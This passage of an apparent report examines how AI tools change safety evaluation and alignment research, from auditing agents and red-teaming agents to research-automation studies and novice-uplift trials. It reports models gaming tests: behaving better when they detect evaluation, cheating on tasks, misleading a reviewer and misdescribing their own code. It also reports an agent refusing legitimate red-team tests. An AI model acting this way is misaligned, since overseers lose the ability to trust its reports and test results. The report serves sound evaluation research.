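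Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent would have caught all three saboteurs by itself if the harmless models had behaved as well as the Claude models Anthropic releases. The harmless models misbehaved in various ways, which hid the difference between them and the saboteurs. The researcher was therefore essential in this case but might not be in an easier one. The researcher also does much the same job in Anthropic's real audits. It is unknown whether a beginner could have done the researcher's work in two hours, or at all.

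### Red-teaming agents

Other agents look for ways past a model's safeguards. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers describe one from Dreadnode, the security company where they work. A person tells the agent in ordinary language what to test. The agent chooses attacks from a library, writes the code, runs the attacks, scores the answers, grades the findings by severity and compiles a report. The company's demonstration took about three hours, and the person wrote no code. Dheekonda and colleagues say the same work used to take weeks. In the company's internal experience, a full assessment takes days.

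The company sells security products, and its evidence for the agent's speed is stronger than its evidence for the quality of the agent's work. Nobody has formally compared the agent's choices with those of expert red-teamers. Dheekonda told Help Net Security, in *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, that skilled people still do better when an attack requires long chains of reasoning, depends heavily on social context or has little precedent. The agent also sometimes refuses a legitimate test because its underlying model classifies the request as harmful, and someone has to notice that the test is missing from the results.

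In the demonstration, the agent produced 232 findings that it labelled critical. Help Net Security expects the valuable skill to shift from building tests to deciding which findings reflect real risks and which are scorer errors. An operator may still need as much security knowledge as before to use such a list, even though producing it takes far less programming.

### What people still do

People still choose which threats to test for. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of how organisations carry out red teaming, said that automated tools need human experts for a "cold start" in any field where there is no data, experience or template. The experts supply the first examples and principles, and the tools build on them. AuditBench illustrates how much the tools depend on this starting material, since seeds about sabotage were little help in finding a model's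 views on animals. AI can suggest threats, and Bloom turns a one-line description of a concern into a hundred scenarios. But deciding which concern deserves the effort depends on who will use the finding and what they could do about it, and an evaluator usually learns that from people outside the test.

People also have to work out whether the model recognised the test, and this is getting harder. In the first Petri release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was rated the least risky of the leading models, but Anthropic cautioned that it often speculated about being in a test, which complicates the comparison. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. OpenAI has reported a similar trend in its newer models, according to *OpenAI says newer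 models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also doesn't show how often Fable 5.2 recognises a test without a hint. But if a model behaves this much better when it treats a task as a test, an evaluator who doesn't know whether it did so can't tell what a low cheating rate means.

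*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 experts for AISI, concludes that the way models adjust their behaviour to tests already threatens the validity of some alignment audits. Tools are helping evaluators detect this. According to Meridian Labs, the judge in the current version of Bloom also scores how realistic each scenario was and whether the target seemed aware of the test. However, such scores rely largely on what the target writes, and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports a weakening of several properties that let overseers follow what a model is doing. When the model leaves no written clue, the evaluator needs another approach, such as AISI's method of running everyday jobs through the test environment.

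Checking the judge means reading transcripts carefully, because both the judge's flags and the model's explanations can be wrong. In AISI's sabotage study, every flagged transcript that people read was a false alarm. In a separate case, a judge flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. peralice skimmed them, found the model's explanations convincing and assumed that the judge had a bug. A closer reading showed that the model had misdescribed its own code and the judge was right.

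Evaluators can do this checking systematically. AISI used an AI monitor to count cheating on its own tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tried it on examples that people had already identified to estimate how many it missed. AISI still presents the resulting counts as minimums. This method needs examples that someone has labelled correctly, so an organisation that stopped reading transcripts altogether would eventually have nothing to check a new monitor against.

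Some evaluations need human participants because they measure what people can do with a model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want evaluators to measure "harmful capability uplift", the extra ability to cause harm that someone gains from a model compared with ordinary tools such as search engines. They recommend comparing three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. If *H*, *A* and *HA* are the scores in the three conditions, then

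uplift = *HA* / *H*, and synergy = *HA* / max(*H*, *A*).

As an invented example, suppose people score 10 without the model and 30 with it, and the model scores 40 alone. Uplift is 3, so the model triples people's scores. Synergy is 0.75, so people would have done better by leaving the task to the model. Testing the model alone would have given the score of 40, but not the uplift or the synergy.

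Auditing agents can't replace these participants, because a simulated user may not get stuck, give up or misunderstand advice where a real one would. Large trials take months to plan and run, which is slow compared with how often new models appear. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and saving trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is dangerously high. Those predictions would have to be based on earlier trials. Someone also has to choose a harmless task to stand in for the dangerous one, and justify the claim that success on the first predicts success on the second.

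### Human expertise and the volume of transcripts

In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) argue that automation should aim to make red-teamers more skilled, whereas most current tools aim to make testing cheaper and faster. They also want red-teamers to keep control over decisions and to have methods that people can adapt to a particular community or kind of harm.

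Zhang and colleagues' main evidence is what happened to content moderators, who remove harmful posts from social media. Platforms brought in automated filters partly to save money, and pressed moderators to keep up with the faster pace. The filters also flagged acceptable posts, including some about LGBTQ+ topics, so moderators spent time on false alarms instead of real harm. Many moderators left. Zhang and colleagues fear that the same will happen in red teaming, and that the field will lose people who have learned to recognise things that automated tools cannot. They would prefer tools that train people, for example by introducing newcomers to disturbing material gradually, or that produce variations on prompts an expert has written.

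This is an argument by analogy, and it predates the tools described here. Moderators apply a platform's rules to existing posts, whereas evaluators also decide what to look for, so their work may be harder to reduce to working through a queue. But an evaluator with 232 critical findings to sort through is in a similar position and could wear out in the same way. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that automation can also spare people from reading hundreds of distressing conversations.

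Hong Shen, one of the co-authors, helped organise a workshop on the same problem at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, in April 2026. In *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (2026), Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues propose building libraries of scenarios and methods for calibrating automated testing against human experts. The organisers accept that testing has to grow, and in HEARTS's identically titled call for workshop participation, they ask how it can do so without wearing down the people whose judgment it relies on.

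People can't read enough transcripts to do this work alone. Anthropic built Petri because models could behave in far more ways than researchers could test by hand. Reading the 2,100 transcripts in the saboteur exercise at ten minutes each would take 350 hours, or nearly nine working weeks, and developers want an answer before they release a model. A team that read everything would have to run far fewer conversations, and might never produce one in which the sabotage appears.

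The saboteur exercise suggests that both sides are right. The researcher can have read only a small fraction of the transcripts in two hours, and would have had little chance of picking useful ones without the judge's scores. But the agent left most of the evidence it had out of its report. Google DeepMind's *Bridging the Scale Gap* (2026) describes a similar division of labour for testing image generators. People use cultural knowledge that automated methods lack to write prompts that look innocent but lead to biased or unsafe pictures, and an automated system expands these into a much larger set. In both cases, automation lets experts cover much more in a few hours, so an organisation might still need experts, but only a few.

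### Matching the tools to the steps of an evaluation

The table sets the tools beside the steps of an evaluation such as AISI's sabotage study.

| Step | What AI tools do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the threat | Suggest ideas | Decide which harm matters and to whom |
| Design scenarios | Petri fills in a seed; Bloom writes scenarios from a description | Write the seed or description; define bad behaviour |
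| Build the environment | Petri simulates tools and files; Dish supplies real coding software | Look for signs that give the test away |
| Run the test | Auditing and red-teaming agents do nearly all of it | Run trials when the test needs human participants |
| Read the transcripts | Judge models score every one | Read those with high scores; check the judge |
| Decide whether the test was valid | Classifiers and judges rate realism and evaluation awareness | Devise control tests; interpret the results |
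| Report and defend the finding | Red-teaming agents grade and compile findings | Decide which findings matter; answer for them |

AI does most in the middle of the process, which involves programming and repetitive reading. In the invented working week, those were the three tasks rated 2 or 3. If AI did all three completely, the evaluator would have ten hours of work left, all rated 5, and the job would have changed as the accounting clerk's did. AI hasn't fully taken them over, since someone still reads the flagged transcripts. Whether AI can also take over the tasks rated 5 depends partly on how good it is at alignment research.

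The change is more welcome for the doctor who can't program. The doctor can now describe a hospital in a seed, let the auditing agent play the patients, and read the scored transcripts the same day. The doctor will be better than most evaluators at spotting dangerous advice in the transcripts, but may not notice that the model had guessed the patients weren't real.

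## How well AI does and judges alignment research

Judging whether a test was valid and defending the finding draw on the same skills as alignment research, so AI's record at that research helps predict whether it could take over these tasks. The results of three studies from 2026 seem to conflict. In one, AI agents outscored 28 experienced safety researchers at correcting misbehaving models. In another, a model chose experiments more efficiently than experts did. In the third, the best model did only slightly better than chance at picking the research proposal that experts preferred.

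### Correcting failures that benchmarks can measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. For each failure, they picked a small open model to correct and three to five public benchmarks (standard tests with automatic scoring).

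Four agents first compile a survey of published methods. Five more then work on the failure in parallel. Each reads the survey and the others' results, searches the web, chooses a method and writes it up as a short paper before seeing any score. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checks the code against the rules, which forbid copying answers from a stronger model or training on benchmark questions. The agent then trains the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scores it. The agent can keep trying for up to 48 hours.

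On each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap to perfection that the method closes:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

If a model answers honestly 60% of the time and training raises this to 90%, the method has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combine the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so uneven results lower the score. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another scores 30%, compared with 50% under an ordinary average. A method scores zero if even one benchmark doesn't improve, or if it clearly damages the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

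Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements mostly held up in Petri audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, counting only the best method from each run, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20%. The lead is much smaller when only the best methods are compared, with Anthropic reporting that the agents' best method on deception did 20% better than the best human proposal.

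The researchers also had no chance to see a score and revise. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure, and the highest of 150 noisy scores will be somewhat too high. The scoring rule also puts a single blind attempt at a disadvantage, because neglecting one benchmark reduces the whole score to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact. The agents needed 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea, or about twenty attempts at their usual pace. Chen and colleagues, who also don't treat this as a direct comparison, have shown that five agents with score feedback can beat a person working without it.

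Five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960 in model use, at about $4 an hour each and not counting the processors, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the human researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets reached similar scores, so experienced researchers' suggestions gave no measurable benefit on these problems. However, both sets of agents had read the same published research and relied heavily on it. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique.

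People had already used their judgment to choose the benchmarks. When the agents worked towards a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, so someone had to know which combination of benchmarks would accurately measure the failure. The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title replaces "reliably" with "well-characterized", which more accurately describes what the agents can do.

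Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned step (some attempts did more than one). Only one of the 39 reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported result. The monitoring may have missed other cheating, but Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. Anthropic warns that future models may not.

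In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked to raise the Petri score of an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. This is impressive, but once an agent has spent 60 hours raising a model's Petri score, a good score is weaker evidence that the model is safe, so an evaluator needs some other test.

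### Choosing experiments

Anthropic's agents wrote their own code, so their success could reflect good programming as much as good ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal to separate the two. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent writes and runs all the code. Human experts use the same coding agent, so neither side gains from being better at programming.

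Jaffe and Sherburn set eight research problems and recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. The main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much of that time the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's hours / model's hours.

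The multiplier is the expert's hours divided by the model's, so if the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The expert is whoever did best on the problem, usually out of about three people. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it was probably more efficient than the best expert, but eight problems are too few to say by how much. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

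The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results relative to the experts' still takes over 14 months to double, so most of the recent acceleration comes from models reaching good results sooner.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that a program can score in minutes. To find out how much this matters, they made versions of four problems that hid the scores and the scoring method from the model, so it had to build its own tests of progress, as researchers normally do. Models got much less out of their computing time, and the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to rule out chance, and no experts attempted these versions, so hiding the scores might have hurt people just as much.

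The transcripts also showed that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any one-off improvement smaller than that. An evaluator that didn't check for chance variation could report that a safeguard works when the model had only scored well by chance.

### Judging research proposals

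TasteVal gives the model a problem, but researchers also have to decide which problems are worth working on. No program can score that decision in minutes, so Baig and colleagues used experts' opinions as the standard in TASTE. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions about AI safety. One proposal was to measure whether a model could use a monitoring system's delays and other visible side effects to evade it.

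Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only clear preferences, where a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored two proposals at least two points apart.

That left 92 pairs of proposals. Scores from researchers outside the discussion favoured the same proposal about 77% of the time, but this estimate often compares one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second. Baig and colleagues got 83% when they used only the 50 pairs where a single outside researcher had scored both proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts 60% of the time, and nearly all the other models' results were consistent with guessing.

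Fable 5 fell short partly because models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it usually chose the less popular proposal in the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models' agreement with the experts on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. This bias may be fairly easy to train away.

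One objection to the comparison is that the researchers could discuss their judgments and the models could not. The team replies that a capable model should gain more from extra thinking time than from a scripted imitation of a discussion, so the fair way to help models is to let them think for longer. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more thinking, but the other models gained little or nothing. The reply is reasonable, though a discussion partner may catch a misreading that a model thinking alone would only build on. The team accepts that it would be more precise to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked.

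A more basic problem is that agreeing with experts isn't the same as being right. A model that rejects the usual approach and finds a better one scores higher on TasteVal but may score lower on TASTE. Baig and colleagues didn't carry out the proposals to see which ones worked.

### When no score is available

AI seems to do best where a program can score the result quickly, and worst where quality is a matter of judgment. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had already found that agents outperformed people on another well-specified problem, training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. But these studies used different models, people and tasks, and those differences could explain the pattern instead.

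A better comparison keeps the model the same. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Opus 4.8, the model behind Anthropic's automated researchers, on two open-ended questions about AI. Each question came from a paper that human researchers had submitted to a leading conference but that was not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. It had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. The human researchers then reviewed its paper as they would any conference submission.

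The agent did all the engineering without help, but the human reviewers firmly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. It proposed directions much like the researchers' own, but dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half its model budget unspent. AI reviewers warned it about many of the faults the human reviewers later found, and it responded by adding caveats to its findings. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same problems appeared.

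Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But the way the agent failed fits the pattern. In Anthropic's study, a bad idea produced a bad score within about an hour, and the agent moved on. Here the warnings came as written criticism, and the agent had to decide for itself whether to start again.

Newer models still seem to have trouble identifying their own best ideas. In *RTASTE*, Kanke (2026) asked six models, including Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to read recent papers about language models, propose five small experiments on each paper and rank them. Other agents then tried to run all 415 experiments, including those ranked last. AI auditors judged 194 to be sound, valuable and new, which is a good yield. But Kanke found no evidence that the experiment a model ranked highest was better than the one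 it wrote first. This may be because models write their best idea first. Human auditors might also have valued the experiments differently.

Poor ranking also matters less when experiments are cheap, because someone who can run all five doesn't need to know in advance which is best. They do still need to recognise the good result afterwards.

### Carlsmith's argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a reason to expect this pattern in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research. To automate a task, developers need to be able to tell whether an AI is doing it well. They can then train the AI on that judgment, or at least keep adjusting it until its work improves. Otherwise, they may get an AI that plays to their biases or exploits flaws in how they measure its work, or one whose work they don't know how to assess.

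Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people judge it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a measurement improved. In normal science, they ask whether the experiment was sound and the interpretation fits the data. Those questions are vaguer, but further experiments tend to expose mistakes. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the effects of future technology, people can only think and argue, and they have a poor record of settling their disagreements.

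Some alignment research is conceptual, such as identifying threats from systems that don't exist yet or deciding whether varied evidence makes a convincing case that a system is safe. Carlsmith worries most about people failing to tell good work from bad in this kind of research, though he says it isn't yet clear that it will be much harder to automate in practice. He also points out that people judging a colleague's research can usually assume the colleague was trying to get it right, but have less reason to assume this about an AI.

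He thinks AI could do a huge amount of experimental alignment research, including research on better ways to check AI's work. He thinks this would help people automate conceptual alignment research safely, so he is not pessimistic overall.

The success of Anthropic's automated researchers fits Carlsmith's argument well, since their task was to raise a score. TasteVal fits too, as experimental science with a score attached. The rejected papers fit less well, because their questions were experimental and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about that kind of research. The agent could run as many experiments as its budget allowed, but they didn't correct its mistakes because it still had to decide how much evidence would answer the question. AI's difficulties seem to begin in experimental research, before the work becomes conceptual.

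Models are also better at some conceptual work than one might expect from the argument. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could rate arguments about philosophy and AI risk as experts do, hold consistent beliefs and solve puzzles in decision theory. Claude Opus 5 scored 73.6, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and the practical maximum is about 91. The leading models' scores have risen steadily since late 2024.

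Yet Opus 5 did no better than chance at choosing between research proposals in TASTE. One likely reason is that an argument's flaws are visible in the text, while a proposal's value depends on what happens when someone carries it out. Another is that the standard for judging arguments was clearer. Cooper and colleagues used a detailed rubric, the same researcher rated nearly all the arguments, and people who rated the same argument agreed fairly well. So the main obstacle may be the lack of an agreed way to tell good work from bad, which is more common in conceptual research but also occurs elsewhere.

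Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) take Carlsmith's concern further in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, arguing that even AI agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone could produce a convincing but wrong case that a system is safe. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. And copies of one model share blind spots, so ten studies that agree may provide little more evidence than one. Anthropic's experiment had a mild form of this last problem, since Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the cheating.

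In most sciences, later work would expose such errors, but a company that wrongly concludes that a powerful AI is safe might release it before that happens. This is a prediction about more capable systems. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch.

Their point about red teaming already applies. Someone has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario and how to interpret what the model did, even though the task looks like one with clear results. A count can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing, as with the refusals that AISI's auditing agent provoked. If AI improves fastest at work that a program can score, it will probably get better at producing such counts sooner than at noticing what is wrong with them.

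### What expertise means when experts disagree

TASTE treats experienced researchers' judgment as the standard, but they often disagreed with each other. Before discussion, they preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterward, but agreement reached 68% for judgments in which the researcher was strongly confident.

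Reviewers outside AI safety also disagree about which papers are good. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

This limits what it can mean to be an expert at choosing research. An employer who asks one senior researcher to rate an applicant's ideas may learn more about the researcher's preferences than about the applicant. A newcomer who ranks proposals differently from an expert isn't necessarily worse at judging them.

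Experience still has some value, since experts can apparently recognise large differences in quality but not small ones. When a confident researcher saw a gap of at least two points between proposals, others agreed around 80% of the time. Many of the proposals were probably close in quality, because they had already survived several rounds of selection by an AI model. The researchers also spent only about ten minutes on each, including discussion, and some proposals were outside their specialities.

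Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. AI could help a newcomer avoid both. In 23% the researchers expected different experimental results, and running the experiment could settle that. In 21% they disagreed about how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality, and more experience may not show who is right.

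Expertise is easier to demonstrate in catching errors. The best experts in TasteVal measured chance variation before trusting an improvement, a practice that anyone can verify and a beginner can copy. Knowing which check an unfamiliar result needs is harder to copy, and TASTE didn't test that skill.

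## How far a newcomer with AI assistance gets

The best evidence that AI lowers the barrier to skilled work comes from experiments in other occupations, where beginners have usually gained most. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) followed 5,172 customer support agents as their company gradually introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. It suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour, and the less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30% more. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. The most skilled agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little.

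Less skilled writers and consultants also gained more from AI than their stronger peers. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang set writing tasks for 453 professionals and gave half of them ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time and wrote better, and the gap between strong and weak writers narrowed. In an experiment with GPT-4 on tasks within the model's abilities, management consultants who had started below average improved by 43%, and those above average by 17%. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* reports that when consultants used AI on a task beyond those abilities, their performance fell by an average of 19 percentage points. It also warns that wrong AI answers can look credible.

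*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites three field experiments at large companies in which an AI coding assistant helped developers complete more tasks, with the largest gains among the less experienced. But employers told MATS Research that senior engineers get more out of AI. Both could be true, since the number of completed tasks doesn't measure how well the code was designed.

In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of Alibaba's customer service agents an AI assistant that diagnosed a customer's problem and proposed a solution. The weakest agents again improved most. On average, customers gave higher ratings but were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days, so the choice of measure matters. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back, possibly because the assistant disrupted the way these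 agents handled several chats at once. AI assistance could likewise make an audit report more pleasing to its readers without making it more accurate.

A trial in Kenya is the main exception to the pattern. Otis, Clarke and colleagues studied 640 small-business owners for five months and gave some of them an AI adviser built on GPT-4. The average effect on revenue and profit was too small to detect. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with AI, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they chose different parts of it to act on. Evaluators' hardest decisions seem more like those of a business owner, who has to decide which of several plausible ideas suits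 one shop, than those of a support agent, who handles many similar problems.

### The GenAI wall

In most of these experiments, AI helped people with work they already did. A newcomer to AI evaluation is moving into a different job, and *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to that. The participants were 78 employees of IG, a British financial technology company. Some were web analysts, who regularly wrote articles for its website. Others were marketing specialists, who did related work but didn't write articles. The rest were technology specialists (data scientists and software developers), whose work was unrelated to either.

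Participants planned an article's structure, keywords and main points, then wrote it. The researchers randomly gave some of them IG's own AI tools, and IG executives scored the results from 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores from Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026).

| Group | Planning without AI | Planning with AI | Writing with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
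| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

In planning, both groups of outsiders, the marketing specialists and the technology specialists, scored about 0.8 points below the web analysts without AI, but all three groups did about equally well with it. In writing, the marketing specialists with AI nearly matched the web analysts. The technology specialists didn't, and their score was almost the same with AI (3.38) as without it (3.42).

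*Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (2026), by Candelon and one of the researchers, Bojinov, attributes this to the distance between a person's own field and the task. A plan follows a template, and even a beginner can tell whether a suggested keyword is reasonable. Writing the article takes many small decisions about tone, emphasis and audience. The marketing specialists knew what a good article looked like, so they could improve the AI's draft. The technology specialists treated the article like technical documentation. They cut persuasive passages, made articles too short to do well in search engines, and deleted the lines that invited readers to act. One data scientist, who didn't fully understand the AI's suggestions, said, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'"

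Harvard Business Review reports that many technology specialists simply pasted the AI's text into their articles. People who make this mistake will produce better articles as models improve, but people who edit out the best parts of the AI's text may not.

The experiment was small, with 78 people, or about 13 for each combination of group and AI access. The executives judged how good the articles seemed but did not measure how many readers they attracted. Three groups are also too few to separate the effect of distance from that of other differences, such as the technology specialists' preference for short, plain text. Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall to move as AI improves.

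### A software engineer, a biologist and a policy graduate

IG's employees were writing marketing articles, so applying this to AI evaluation is an inference. But if the explanation is right, it makes sense to ask how far a newcomer is from each task, because the same person can be close to one and far from another.

A software engineer already has much of the skill needed to build and run test environments. They can read AI-written code, trace a fault and tell whether a simulated company's computers behave like real ones. They are less prepared to judge whether the test measured the right thing. An engineer could fix every bug in AISI's sabotage environment and still report refusals without realizing that the auditing agent had provoked them, because the software would have been working as designed.

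A biologist who has run laboratory experiments knows why a result needs a control and a repeat, and can recognise dangerous biological advice in a transcript. AI can write the code, and the biologist will notice if it doesn't run. Code that runs but gives the target model the wrong tools is harder to spot. It is also harder to spot a model that behaves better because it has detected the test, since biologists don't have to check for this when they experiment on cells.

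A policy graduate is probably best prepared for the beginning and end of an evaluation. The graduate may know what decision an official faces and what evidence would change it, and can explain the finding to the people who must act on it. With AI, the graduate could probably write a convincing evaluation plan, as the technology specialists did for an article. Most of the work in between is unfamiliar, so the graduate would have trouble telling a good AI-written test from a poor one. A graduate who had spent a year assessing drug trials would be much better prepared, so a degree is only a rough guide to how far someone would get.

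The engineer and the biologist would probably do better together than either would with only AI to help, because each can check work that the other can't. An organisation hiring outsiders might therefore get better results by putting them in mixed teams than by expecting AI to turn each one into someone who can do the whole evaluation.

### Beginners using AI in biology

Researchers have also run trials in biology to find out whether AI could help beginners do dangerous work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments tried to solve hard problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use AI models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. Experts had attempted four of the eight sets of problems, and the novices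 with AI beat them on three. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so they might have beaten the novices if they had been given the same AI and time.

The uplift was large, but the models often did better alone than the novices did with them (a synergy below 1). A newcomer like this can produce good work with AI, but an employer has little reason to hire them if the AI does better alone. Zhang, Knight and colleagues infer that the novices weren't getting the best out of the models, which some training might fix.

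AI helped beginners much less in a physical laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners to work independently for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group tended to get further, though, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

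In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Beginners with AI sent in their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but they asked for the right ones about equally often, so AI had not made them better at noticing a mistake.

An audit is done on a computer, like the problems that novices with AI solved well, but it resembles the laboratory work in having many steps that depend on each other, so an early mistake can ruin the result. Both trials used models from around mid-2025, so novices with today's models would presumably get further at either kind of work.

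### The checking problem

The struggling shopkeepers, the technology specialists and the laboratory beginners all had difficulty telling good AI output from bad. People who can't tell the difference can't safely rely on AI for good results.

Suppose an AI draws 100 conclusions about some tests, and 90 are right. An expert rejects 80% of the wrong conclusions and 10% of the right ones. The expert therefore accepts 2 wrong conclusions and 81 right ones, so about 2.4% of the accepted conclusions are wrong. A newcomer who can't tell right conclusions from wrong ones rejects 30% of each, and so accepts 7 wrong ones and 63 right ones. Rejecting that many makes the newcomer look careful, but 10% of the accepted conclusions are wrong, the same as if nobody had checked.

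If *p* is the share of the AI's conclusions that are right, *c* the share of wrong ones that the checker rejects, and *f* the share of right ones that the checker rejects, then

error rate after checking = (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) + *p*(1 − *f*)].

Checking reduces the error rate only if *c* is greater than *f*.

If the AI improves until 98% of its conclusions are right, the newcomer's error rate falls to 2%, slightly lower than the expert's was with the weaker AI. This is a good argument for the optimists, because it shows that a better model can make up for a lack of skill in checking, at least for ordinary mistakes. But someone has to establish that the model is right 98% of the time, and that requires testing it on cases where a person already knows the answer. The error rate also counts every mistake equally, although the worst mistake in an audit is to miss a rare but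 serious problem.

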